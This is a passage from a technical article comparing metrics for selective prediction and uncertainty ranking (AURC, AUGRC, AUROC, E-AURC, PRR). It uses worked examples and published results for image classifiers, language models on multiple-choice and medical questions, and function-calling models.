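Traub and colleagues require this second property of any measure that combines accuracy with ranking, but some measures lack it. One of these averages the F1 score, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system gives. They calculated that, for perfectly ordered answers, this average rises with accuracy only until accuracy reaches about 56 percent. By their formula, a perfectly ordered model scores about 0.71 at that accuracy, while a model that is always right scores 0.61, even though higher scores are supposed to be better.

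AURC lacks the property too. Traub and colleagues built an example with three confidence scores, each ranking 20 predictions. The first and second had the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but the second had a better AURC. The third had a lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, and its AURC was still better. The same thing can happen with ten answers:

| Answers, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
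|---|---|---|---|---|
| W R R R R R R W W W | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.140 |
| R R R W R W R W R W | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.218 | 0.140 |
| R R R W W W R W R W | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.302 | 0.195 |

The first model's AURC is poor almost entirely because one error is ranked first, which adds 0.293. AUGRC is the same for the first two models and worse for the third.

Traub and colleagues regard this behaviour of AURC as an error because it violates their requirements, which take AUROC as the standard for ranking. A user may have a different standard. Someone who accepts only the three most confident answers gets a wrong answer from the first model and none from the third. The two models do equally well with four answers, and the first does better with five or more. AURC ranks the third model higher because its advantage at the lowest coverages outweighs the first model's advantage at higher ones.

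Generalized risk has a weakness at the same end of the curve. A system that answers 1 percent of the questions and gets all of those wrong has the same generalized risk, 1 percent, as a system that answers everything and is wrong 1 percent of the time. The two are equivalent for someone counting undetected errors across all incoming questions, but not for someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. Selective risk distinguishes them because it is 100 percent for the first system and 1 percent for the second.

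Traub and colleagues' experiments, from 2024, used image classifiers. In one, they compared two confidence scores on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. DG-Res takes its score from an extra output that a network learns to use to abstain. MCD-PE runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, averages the predictions, and measures how widely the average is spread over the categories. DG-Res had higher accuracy and better ranking, but MCD-PE had the better AURC.

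DG-Res had a poor AURC because of a few confident errors out of 446 in total. Four of them produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, all before the system had answered 27 percent of the pictures. The researchers found ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among the most confident errors of both methods. In such cases, AURC can penalise a model heavily for a mistake in the test set.

They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by AURC and then by AUGRC. To check that the results did not depend on which images were in the test set, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. In the rankings for the original CIFAR-10 test set, DG-Res rose from eighth to third and MCD-PE fell from fifth to seventh.

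Their full results also show some limits to the disagreement. On the original test sets of all six datasets, the same method, or the same group of tied methods, ranked first under both metrics. Part of the change lower in the rankings arose because they also used each metric to choose some of the training settings. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet, the top three methods under AURC and AUGRC differ when the settings for each ranking are chosen with its own metric, but are the same when the settings for both are chosen with AUGRC.

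### Attempts to take accuracy out

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, classifies AURC as a ranking metric, along with AUROC and several others. Of the 146 surveyed papers that tested a score against answer correctness, 81 reported only metrics from this class. The shared label can mislead readers who compare models of different accuracy, because AURC can improve even when ranking does not.

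The same class includes the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the answers given against the share withheld. Accuracy at each point is one minus selective risk, and the share withheld is one minus coverage. Reversing the horizontal axis does not change the area, so the area under this curve is 1 − AURC, and reporting both adds no information. For Model P, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.811.

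Researchers who want a measure of ranking alone have tried to subtract or divide out the part of AURC that comes from accuracy. E-AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering:

$$\text{E-AURC}=\text{AURC}-\big[e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)\big]$$

A perfect ordering scores 0 at any accuracy, as intended, but a random ordering's score varies with accuracy. Its E-AURC is −(1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*), the difference in the last column of the first table. For example, suppose one model has an accuracy of 20 percent, another has an accuracy of 80 percent, and each gives all its answers the same confidence. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, because their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If ties are broken at random, their expected E-AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178 on a test of 100 questions, and 0.322 and 0.179 on a very large test. The more accurate model appears to be much better at ranking, although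 neither model ranks its answers.

With random ordering, E-AURC is highest at an accuracy of about 37 percent and falls on either side. A model that is right 5 percent of the time gets 0.150, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of the model that is right 80 percent of the time. Galil and colleagues also concluded that E-AURC remains sensitive to accuracy.

Normalized AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed, fixes both ends of the scale. It divides E-AURC by the difference between random and perfect ordering:

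$$\text{normalized AURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{e-\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, so the two constant-score models now both score 1. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is one minus normalized AURC, so a random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Model P has a normalized AURC of 0.264 and a PRR of 0.736.

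Traub and colleagues object that this rescaling does not change the weights of the errors. For any one set of answers, normalized AURC ranks the confidence scores in the same order as AURC, and a single confident error still has a large effect.

Accuracy still affects scores between the two fixed ends. Duplicating each of Model P's wrong answers leaves AUROC unchanged but raises normalized AURC from 0.264 to 0.283 and lowers PRR from 0.736 to 0.717. Both changes are much smaller than the rise in AURC, so normalization removes most of the effect of accuracy in this example. But a small difference in PRR between two models of different accuracy may still be unrelated to how well they rank their answers.

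The same subtraction can be applied to AUGRC, where it is easier to see what remains. The second term of the AUGRC formula is the value for a perfect ordering, so subtracting it leaves

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})$$

Traub and colleagues describe this remainder as a pure measure of ranking, rescaled by the chance that a pair of answers has one right and one wrong. Because of the rescaling, models with the same AUROC can have different remainders if their accuracies differ. With an AUROC of 0.8, the remainder is 0.050 for a model that is right half the time and 0.018 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. The constant-score models with accuracies of 20 and 80 percent both have a remainder of 0.08, but only because their accuracies are equally far from one half. A constant-score model with an accuracy of 50 percent has a remainder of 0.125.

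Dividing by the difference between random and perfect ordering, which for AUGRC is acc(1 − acc)/2, removes this factor too. On the scale of PRR, with 0 for random and 1 for perfect ordering, the result is

$$2\times\text{AUROC}-1$$

Fully removing accuracy from AUGRC therefore gives AUROC on a different scale. A researcher who wants to measure only ranking, and accepts counting every pair equally, gains nothing by starting from AUGRC.

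### Why perfect ordering may be out of reach

E-AURC, normalized AURC and PRR all compare a confidence score with a perfect ordering, which may be unattainable. Reaching it would require predicting whether each answer is right, and even the best score may only be able to estimate the probability that an answer is right.

Suppose a model gets two kinds of question equally often and answers 90 percent of one kind and 30 percent of the other correctly. Within each kind, no information available when it answers distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The best possible confidence score therefore ranks all answers to the first kind above all answers to the second. Overall accuracy is 60 percent, so a perfect ordering would give an AURC of 0.094. The best possible confidence score has an AURC of 0.192 and an AUROC of 0.81. Its E-AURC is 0.099, which no other confidence score could lower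 without new information.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed this shortfall in more detail. At each coverage, they compare the accuracy of the answers given with the accuracy that a perfect ordering would achieve, and call the difference the selective-classification gap. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals E-AURC. They trace it to five sources:

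- **Noise in the task.** The input does not determine the correct answer, so even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong.
- **Limits of the model.** The model is too simple to match the best possible predictor.
- **Ranking error.** The confidence score puts the answers in a different order from their true probabilities of being right.
- **A finite test.** The measured gap varies with the sample of questions.
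- **Practical imperfections.** Training stops short of the best solution, or the test data differ from the training data.

Only the ranking error directly concerns how the score orders the answers. In the example with two kinds of question, the ranking error is zero because the score already orders the answers by their probability of being right, but the gap is still large.

Rabanser and Papernot tested several ways to reduce the gap in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order of the answers. The gap widened when they corrupted the test images more severely and when they tested a cancer detector on images from a different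 hospital.

They also found smaller gaps in larger networks and concluded that limited capacity is a major cause of the gap. But larger networks usually make fewer errors, and E-AURC depends on the error rate. With random scores, raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent lowers E-AURC from 0.306 to 0.179 without improving the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of the gap interact, since a more capable model often has both better answers and better confidence scores, which makes it hard to determine how much each source contributes.

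## When do the two metrics put models in opposite orders?

AUROC and AURC can rank two models in opposite orders because one model is more accurate, or because the metrics weight the same misplaced errors differently. If the models are equally accurate, only the difference in weighting can reverse the order.

One curve dominates another if it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Higher is better for ROC curves, and lower is better for risk-coverage curves.

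### Equal accuracy

Ding and colleagues proved that, for two equally accurate models, one model's ROC curve dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. A model with lower selective risk at some coverage has given more right answers and fewer wrong ones than its rival, which puts it ahead on both ROC axes. Conversely, if a model's ROC curve is higher at some point, it has given more right answers than its rival for the same number of errors. By the time the rival has given as many answers in total, it has made at least one more error, so its selective risk is higher.

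When one of two equally accurate models dominates, AUROC, AURC and AUGRC therefore all prefer it. AUGRC agrees with AUROC even when the curves cross, because it depends only on AUROC and accuracy. AURC can disagree, as in this pair of models that each get six of ten questions right:

| | Answers, most confident first | Ranks of wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | W R R R R R R W W W | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0.750 | 0.358 | 0.140 |
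| Model T | R R R W R W W R R W | 4, 6, 7, 10 | 0.708 | 0.232 | 0.150 |

AUROC and AUGRC rank Model S higher, while AURC ranks Model T higher. With up to three answers, Model T makes no errors and Model S makes one. They have the same number of errors at four and five answers. Model S has fewer at six, seven and eight, and the two are equal again once all questions are answered.

The ranks of the wrong answers explain the disagreement. The number of correctly ordered pairs is

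$$\text{(sum of the ranks of the wrong answers)}-\frac{n_W(n_W+1)}{2}$$

where $n_W$ is the number of wrong answers. At a fixed accuracy, AUROC therefore depends only on the average rank of the errors, and moving an error down one place is worth the same anywhere in the list. Model S's errors have an average rank of 7 and Model T's 6.75, so AUROC favours Model S.

In AURC, the effect of such a move depends on where it happens. The formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) implies that moving an error from rank *r* to rank *r* + 1 lowers its weight by 1/*r*. Moving an error from first place to second therefore lowers its weight by 1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 1/9. Model S's most confident error is three places higher than Model T's, which adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, to Model S's total weight. Two of its other errors are each two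 places lower than Model T's, which subtracts only about 0.58. Dividing the difference by the ten questions gives the gap of about 0.126 between their AURCs.

Ding and colleagues described AURC as consistent with AUROC when the predictions stay the same, but their theorem supports this only when one curve dominates the other. In their summary of the dispute, Rabanser and Papernot note that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve. That area equals one minus AURC.

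*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies selective prediction for identifying molecules from mass spectra, says that a model's base error rate and the ranking quality of its confidence score together determine its AURC. Models S and T have the same base error rate, yet the one with the lower AUROC has the better AURC. Ranking quality in this sense is therefore not what AUROC measures.

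### When one model is at least as safe throughout

If the models differ in accuracy, the equivalence between the two kinds of curve no longer holds. Model Q is the version of Model P whose fifth, sixth and eighth answers have become wrong:

R R R W W W W W W W

Model Q has a better AUROC than Model P (1.0 vs. 0.833) but a worse AURC (0.371 vs. 0.189, where lower is better).

| Answers given | Errors by P | Errors by Q | Selective risk of P | Selective risk of Q |
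|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 29% | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 63% |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 40% | 70% |

Model Q has a perfect AUROC, but its selective risk is never lower than Model P's, and from five answers onwards it is higher. A user who tolerates a selective risk of 20 percent can accept six answers from Model P but only three from Model Q.

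Model Q's ROC curve nevertheless dominates Model P's, the reverse of their order on the risk-coverage plot, because each ROC axis shows a fraction of a model's own right or wrong answers. After six answers, Model Q has given all three of its right answers, while Model P has given five of its six right answers. Model P still has the lower risk at that point because more of the answers it has given are right.

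A model whose risk-coverage curve is dominated cannot have the better AURC, because AURC is the average height of that curve. The same holds for AUGRC, which is 0.12 for Model P and 0.245 for Model Q. The measures designed to remove the effect of accuracy rank Model Q higher. E-AURC is 0 for Model Q and 0.076 for Model P, and PRR is 1 for Model Q and 0.736 for Model P. Ding and colleagues object to E-AURC for this reason, saying it has the same problem as AUROC when the predictions differ.

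A model whose risk-coverage curve dominates another's is at least as accurate, because risk at full coverage is the error rate. So if the less accurate of two models has the better AURC, their curves must cross. The curves also cross in Traub and colleagues' toy example, where a confidence score with lower accuracy and lower AUROC has the better AURC.

### When the curves cross

Galil and colleagues constructed a case in which the model with the better AUROC is useful. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay about the same. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

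Model B has an AUROC of 1, and Model A has an AUROC of 0.5. An investor who ignores Model B's predictions with a confidence of 0.4 will make no mistakes using the rest, whereas each of Model A's predictions has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. However, Model A has the better AURC. It also does better on a common measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B.

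Galil and colleagues give AURCs of 0.05 for Model A and 0.12 for Model B. The figure for Model B appears to be a mistake. With a perfect ordering and an error rate of 0.6, AURC is

$$0.6+0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.233$$

This is the lowest AURC that a model with 40 percent accuracy can have on a large test, and the minimum is slightly higher on a small one. A perfectly ordered model would need an accuracy of about 55 percent to reach 0.12. Another appendix in the same paper gives AURCs for perfect orderings at error rates of 20 and 80 percent, and they agree with the calculation used here. The correction doesn't change the order of the two models, but it raises the ratio of Model B's AURC to Model A's from just over two to more than four.

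Model A's selective risk is 5 percent at every coverage. Model B's is zero until it has given all its right answers, at a coverage of 40 percent, and then rises towards 60 percent. It reaches 5 percent when

$$1-\frac{0.4}{c}=0.05,\qquad c=\frac{0.4}{0.95}\approx 0.421$$

Model B has lower risk at coverages below about 42 percent, and Model A has lower risk above that. AURC weights all coverage levels equally, so it favors Model A, whose advantage above 42 percent is much larger than Model B's below it.

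Whether an investor should prefer Model B depends on how much money Model A's wrong predictions lose. Suppose a right prediction earns one unit and a wrong one loses *L* units. Over 100 stocks, Model A earns 95 − 5*L* if the investor follows every prediction, and Model B earns 40 if the investor follows only the confident ones. Model B therefore earns more when *L* is greater than 11. Model B's confident predictions are free of risk, as Galil and colleagues say, but the investor still makes more money with Model A when *L* is below 11.

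Overall accuracy alone does not show Model B's strength. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) noted in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* that earlier comparisons of gene-expression classifiers required each method to classify every sample, however unsure it was. Such a comparison uses only the full-coverage end of the curve, where Model A is 95 percent accurate and Model B is 40 percent accurate.

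In their 2023 survey, Galil and colleagues also found two real image classifiers that the metrics rank in opposite orders. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. But its AUROC was the lowest in the survey, and its selective accuracy did not reliably exceed 95 percent at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95 percent accurate at every coverage below 50 percent.

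They argue that AURC could lead a developer to deploy EfficientNet-V2-XL even though its selective risk is worse than another model's at most coverages. This objection is strong for a user who needs 95 percent accuracy and can leave half the pictures to a person, but EfficientNet-V2-XL is the better choice for a user who wants a label on every picture. Its AURC can be better only because its lead at high coverage outweighs the other model's lead at low coverage. The result also depends on the default confidence score, which Cattelan and Silva replaced with a much better one for this network.

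In both the stock-market pair and the pair of Models P and Q, one model has higher accuracy, a better AURC and a lower AUROC. Yet Model B is safer than Model A at low coverage, while Model Q is never safer than Model P. Ding and colleagues argued that accuracy and AUROC together cannot determine which model is better at selective prediction, and that AURC can. These two pairs show that even with AURC added, a researcher has to compare the risk-coverage curves to tell whether one model is better at every coverage level. Galil and colleagues similarly say that two risk-coverage curves are not necessarily comparable unless one dominates the other.

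### How much accuracy a better ranking can offset

We can use the two reference orderings to calculate how large an accuracy gap must be to outweigh perfect ranking. Suppose one model has error rate *e* and confidence scores unrelated to correctness, while a second has a higher error rate *f* and a perfect ordering. AUROC is always higher for the second model, at 1 compared with 0.5.

Under AUGRC, the model with random scores gets *e*/2 and the perfectly ordered one gets *f*²/2. They tie when

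$$f=\sqrt{e}$$

If the model with random scores is wrong 10 percent of the time, AUGRC prefers it to any perfectly ordered model that is wrong more than 31.6 percent of the time. Under AURC, the tie is at

$$f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)=e$$

which has to be solved numerically. For an error rate of 10 percent, the answer is 41.2 percent.

| Error rate with random scores | Error rate of an equally good perfectly ordered model, by AUGRC | Error rate of an equally good perfectly ordered model, by AURC |
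|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 22.4% | 29.9% |
| 10% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| 20% | 44.7% | 56.1% |
| 40% | 63.2% | 74.8% |

When errors are rare, the AURC crossover is close to the square root of 2*e*, about 1.4 times the AUGRC crossover. The perfectly ordered model can make more errors under AURC and still match the other model because AURC gives more weight to low coverage, where the perfectly ordered model makes none. In the investment example, Model B has an accuracy of 40 percent and would need at least 70 percent to match Model A under AURC and about 78 percent under AUGRC.

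Between the two crossovers, AURC and AUGRC rank the models in opposite orders. A perfectly ordered model that is wrong 35 percent of the time has an AURC of 0.070, better than the 0.100 of the model with random scores and a 10 percent error rate. But its AUGRC is 0.061, worse than that model's 0.050. The risk-coverage curves cross at a coverage of (1 − *f*)/(1 − *e*), or 72 percent here. Above that coverage the perfectly ordered model is riskier, even though AUROC and AURC both rank it higher.

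For orderings between perfect and random, the AUGRC formula gives the AUROC a model needs to make up for lower accuracy. A model with 90 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.023. To match it, a model with 88 percent accuracy needs an AUROC of 0.85, one with 85 percent needs 0.91, and one with 80 percent needs 0.98. Below about 78.6 percent accuracy, even a perfect ordering is not enough. The same calculation is not possible for AURC because models with the same accuracy and AUROC can have different AURCs.

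In the survey of 523 image classifiers by Galil and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, raising AUROC from the bottom of that range to the top would improve AUGRC about as much as raising accuracy by six percentage points. A model near that level that is more than six points less accurate than another would therefore still have the worse AUGRC, even if its AUROC were higher by the full range. Reversals between AUROC and AUGRC should be common when the models being compared vary widely in accuracy but not in AUROC.

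The table sets out the possible combinations, with selective risk as the guide to which model is safer.

| Case | Models compared | AUROC prefers | AURC prefers | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, one curve dominates | P, and P with its first answer made wrong | P | P | P at every coverage |
| Same order, curves cross | 10% errors with random scores, and 35% errors in perfect order | Perfect order | Perfect order | Perfect order below 72% coverage, random scores above |
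| Reversal, one curve dominates | P and Q | Q | P | P from five answers, equal before that |
| Reversal, curves cross, equal accuracy | S and T | S | T | T with up to three answers, S with six to eight |
| Reversal, curves cross, unequal accuracy | A and B | B | A | B below 42% coverage, A above |
| Reversal, curves cross, real classifiers | EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM | ViT-B/32-SAM | EfficientNet-V2-XL | ViT-B/32-SAM below 50% coverage, EfficientNet-V2-XL at full coverage |

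## Do the rankings disagree for real language models?

Checking for reversals among language models requires AUROC and AURC for the same models on the same questions. Accuracy and AUROC are also enough, because the AUGRC formula turns them into a second ranking. Three studies from 2026 publish such figures. Their reversals come from both causes described above, differences in accuracy and different weights on the same errors, but many of the gaps are small.

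### Five small models on multiple-choice questions

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The models were Phi-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model's answer was the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under that model, so the models did not write out answers.

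Phalod then gave each answer two confidence scores. For the average-likelihood score, Phalod converted the averages into probabilities that add up to 1 across the options and took the chosen option's probability. For the self-verification score, Phalod had the model judge its own answer as true or false, as Terven and colleagues did.

These are the results for self-verification on ARC-Challenge with the study's default prompt. The last two columns, AUGRC and normalized AURC, are calculated here from Phalod's published figures.

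| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC (calculated) | Normalized AURC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.602 | 0.886 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.492 | 0.765 | 0.298 | 0.188 | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.275 | 0.169 | 0.43 |
| TinyLlama | 0.279 | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.355 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | 0.278 | 0.463 | 0.751 | 0.368 | 1.08 |

Qwen-1.5B has a higher AUROC than Phi-2 but a worse AURC. The other models keep their places.

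The AUROC gap between these two models is 0.006, too small to count as a real difference in ranking ability. Phalod's confidence intervals compare two scores on one model, so none of them applies to this gap, but they give some idea of the noise. Self-verification had a higher AUROC than average likelihood by 0.212 for Phi-2 (95 percent interval 0.173 to 0.253) and by 0.208 for Qwen-1.5B (0.164 to 0.251), so each interval extends about 0.04 to either side. Changing the wording of the verification prompt moved the two AUROCs by 0.004 and 0.005, nearly as much as the gap. With the new wording, Qwen-1.5B still had the better AUROC, at 0.770 against 0.755 for Phi-2, and the worse AURC, at 0.296 against 0.278.

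The two models therefore rank their answers about equally well, but Phi-2 gets more of them right. In the AUGRC formula, the term that depends only on accuracy is 0.020 worse for Qwen-1.5B, and its slightly higher AUROC offsets only 0.001 of that. Qwen-1.5B would need an AUROC of about 0.84 to match Phi-2's AUGRC. Normalized AURC, like AUROC, ranks Qwen-1.5B above Phi-2.

Whether Phi-2 or Qwen-1.5B is the safer choice depends on the threshold. When each model answers half the questions, Phi-2 gets 26.8 percent of its answers wrong and Qwen-1.5B gets 32.1 percent wrong. But if a user tolerates at most 10 percent errors, Qwen-1.5B can answer 9.6 percent of the questions and Phi-2 can answer 7.3 percent. Their risk-coverage curves cross at low coverage, where the figures are based on few questions.

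The average-likelihood score produces larger changes of order. On TruthfulQA, the DeepSeek model comes first by AUROC and fourth by AURC.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC (calculated) | Normalized AURC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.514 | 0.272 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.439 | 0.611 | 0.488 | 0.253 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.416 | 0.212 | 0.84 |
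| Phi-2 | 0.468 | 0.590 | 0.478 | 0.244 | 0.85 |
| TinyLlama | 0.265 | 0.562 | 0.691 | 0.355 | 0.87 |

The top four AUROCs are within 0.024 of each other, while the same models' accuracies range from 40 to 53 percent. Reversals should be common when AUROCs are this close and accuracies differ this much. AURC and AUGRC both rank the five models in order of accuracy, while normalized AURC ranks them in the same order as AUROC.

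The AUROC ranking does not always match the normalized AURC ranking exactly. With the average-likelihood score on ARC-Challenge, the three best models have AUROCs between 0.547 and 0.557, and normalized AURC orders them differently. These AUROCs are so close to 0.5, the value for random ordering, that neither ranking of the three means much.

These models are also weak by current standards. DeepSeek and TinyLlama got about 28 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions right, little better than guessing among four options. DeepSeek's model learned to write out its reasoning before answering, which this method doesn't allow, so its scores here are a poor guide to its ordinary performance.

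### Five OpenAI models on medical cases

When a model is more accurate, its AUROC is estimated from fewer errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 45 invented case descriptions. Each model had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from probable Alzheimer-type disease or from depression, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence, added conflicting signs or left information out, and presented every case with three versions of the prompt. Nine cases were designed to be undecidable. The other 36 had a right answer, so each model had 108 trials that could be marked right or wrong.

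Nazzal reports accuracy and AUROC but not AURC, so the second ranking here uses AUGRC. The error counts in the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Errors in 108 trials | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0 | 1.000 | undefined | 0 |
| gpt-5 | 6 | 0.944 | 0.919 | 0.0058 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, in the model comparison | 6 | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.0082 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 | 0.963 | 0.786 | 0.0083 |
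| gpt-4.1-nano, in the main results | 7 | 0.935 | 0.876 | 0.0096 |
| gpt-5-nano | 31 | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.114 |

gpt-4.1-nano is well ahead of gpt-4.1-mini on AUROC, but the two are almost level on AUGRC because gpt-4.1-mini makes fewer errors but gives them relatively high confidence. Nazzal's paper contains two slightly different results for gpt-4.1-nano, one with six errors and one with seven. With six, gpt-4.1-nano leads on AUGRC by 0.0001, which is about one of the 11,664 possible pairs of draws from 108 answers; with seven, gpt-4.1-mini leads by 0.0013. Neither lead is a reason to choose one model over the other, especially as all seven errors came from two of the study's conditions, both with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type disease.

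A more accurate model can have a worse AUGRC. Gpt-5 makes two more errors than gpt-4.1-mini, but its AUGRC is better because its AUROC is 0.133 higher. When both models are right more than 94 percent of the time, an AUROC difference of that size outweighs two points of accuracy. A clinic that wanted an answer to every case would still get fewer errors from gpt-4.1-mini.

Gpt-5.5 had the best record, with no errors, so its AUROC is undefined and it is missing from the AUROC ranking. Its confidence still varied with the evidence. Nazzal concludes that newer or nominally stronger models did not necessarily separate their right answers from their wrong ones better. That is a fair reading of the four models with an AUROC, but the test provides no evidence either way about gpt-5.5, and it would be a mistake to treat the AUROC ranking as an order of preference.

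### When a new score reorders the models

So far, AURC has mostly followed accuracy, but it doesn't have to. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) measured AURC for nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using two scores for the same multiple-choice answers. One score was the probability of the chosen option. The other came from a probe, a small statistical model trained on graded answers to predict errors from how the language model's internal state changes from layer to layer.

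On MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B had an AURC of 0.505 with the option probability as its confidence score, worse than DeepSeek-7B's 0.347. With the probe, Llama-3.2-3B improved to 0.287 and DeepSeek-7B only to 0.332, which reversed their ranking. Both models' answers stayed the same, so the change came entirely from the confidence scores, as it did for the image classifiers that Cattelan and Silva fixed.

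Eusebi and colleagues' main results report AURC but not accuracy or an overall AUROC, so they cannot show whether AUROC would have ranked the nine models differently. They show that a model's AURC ranking depends on both the model and the confidence score used. If a comparison of two models uses a poor score for one of them, the result may mostly reflect the quality of that score.

### Scores compared on one model

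When two scores apply to the same answers, only the weighting of errors can make AUROC and AURC disagree. Phalod's study provides data for 20 such comparisons between self-verification and average likelihood, from five models, two sets of questions and two verification prompts. The metrics disagree in only one, Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA with the alternative prompt, where self-verification has the higher AUROC (0.620 against 0.611) but the worse AURC (0.500 against 0.488). Its error rate is slightly lower at 80 percent coverage (50.8 percent against 52.8), so it must be higher at some other coverage levels. The interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.046 to 0.063, so chance could easily account for this case.

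The two metrics disagree much more often when the scores being compared lead to different answers. Phalod also tested a total-likelihood score, which adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens instead of averaging them, and this often leads to a different option. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, self-verification has the better AUROC, 0.759 against 0.693, but total likelihood has the better AURC, 0.233 against 0.275. The same happens with Qwen-1.5B.

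Phalod does not report the accuracy of the answers chosen by total likelihood, but the published error rates show that it was higher than the accuracy of the answers that self-verification checked. At 80 percent coverage, Phi-2 got 32.7 percent of its answers wrong with total likelihood, or 26.2 percent of all questions. Even if every remaining answer was wrong, the overall error rate would be 46.2 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for the answers that self-verification checked. Some of the remaining answers were presumably right, so the real difference is probably larger. For Qwen-1.5B, the same calculation gives an accuracy of at least 50.1 percent with total likelihood, compared with 49.2 percent for the answers that self-verification checked.

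Someone who looked only at AUROC would therefore run an extra verification step and, at most levels of coverage, get more errors than with total likelihood, which needs no second pass through the model. Jaeger and colleagues warned about this problem in image classifiers.

### Deciding which function calls to withhold

A language model can take actions as well as answer questions. In function calling, it receives a list of functions, such as one that plays songs or transfers money, and writes out a call with the details filled in. A wrong call may have irreversible effects, so developers may want to withhold the least certain calls.

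In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring uncertainty in function calls on eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used 1,000 requests from four types of task. Some requests offered several functions to choose from, and some needed more than one call. They counted a call as correct if its structure matched the reference answer, and they excluded the few outputs that were not valid code.

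One of their scores is the likelihood of the whole call, computed by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Another is semantic entropy, for which they sampled ten more calls for the same request, grouped those with the same content, and measured how widely the samples were spread over the groups. A wide spread means low confidence. For each request, they applied every score to the same original call, so accuracy did not vary between scores.

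Ye and colleagues used a partial version of PRR to measure what happens when a system withholds only a few calls. It covers the error rate as the share of withheld calls grows from zero to either 30 or 50 percent. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Normalized AURC (lower is better) | PRR up to 30% withheld | PRR up to 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
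| Likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by content | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by exact text | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Least likely token | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Average token likelihood | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The likelihood of all tokens scores higher on AUROC than semantic entropy grouped by content. Semantic entropy does better, at 0.43 against 0.40, when the system can withhold at most 30 percent of calls, but likelihood is narrowly ahead again when the limit is 50 percent. Normalized AURC, which covers the whole risk-coverage curve, also favors likelihood, by a wide margin.

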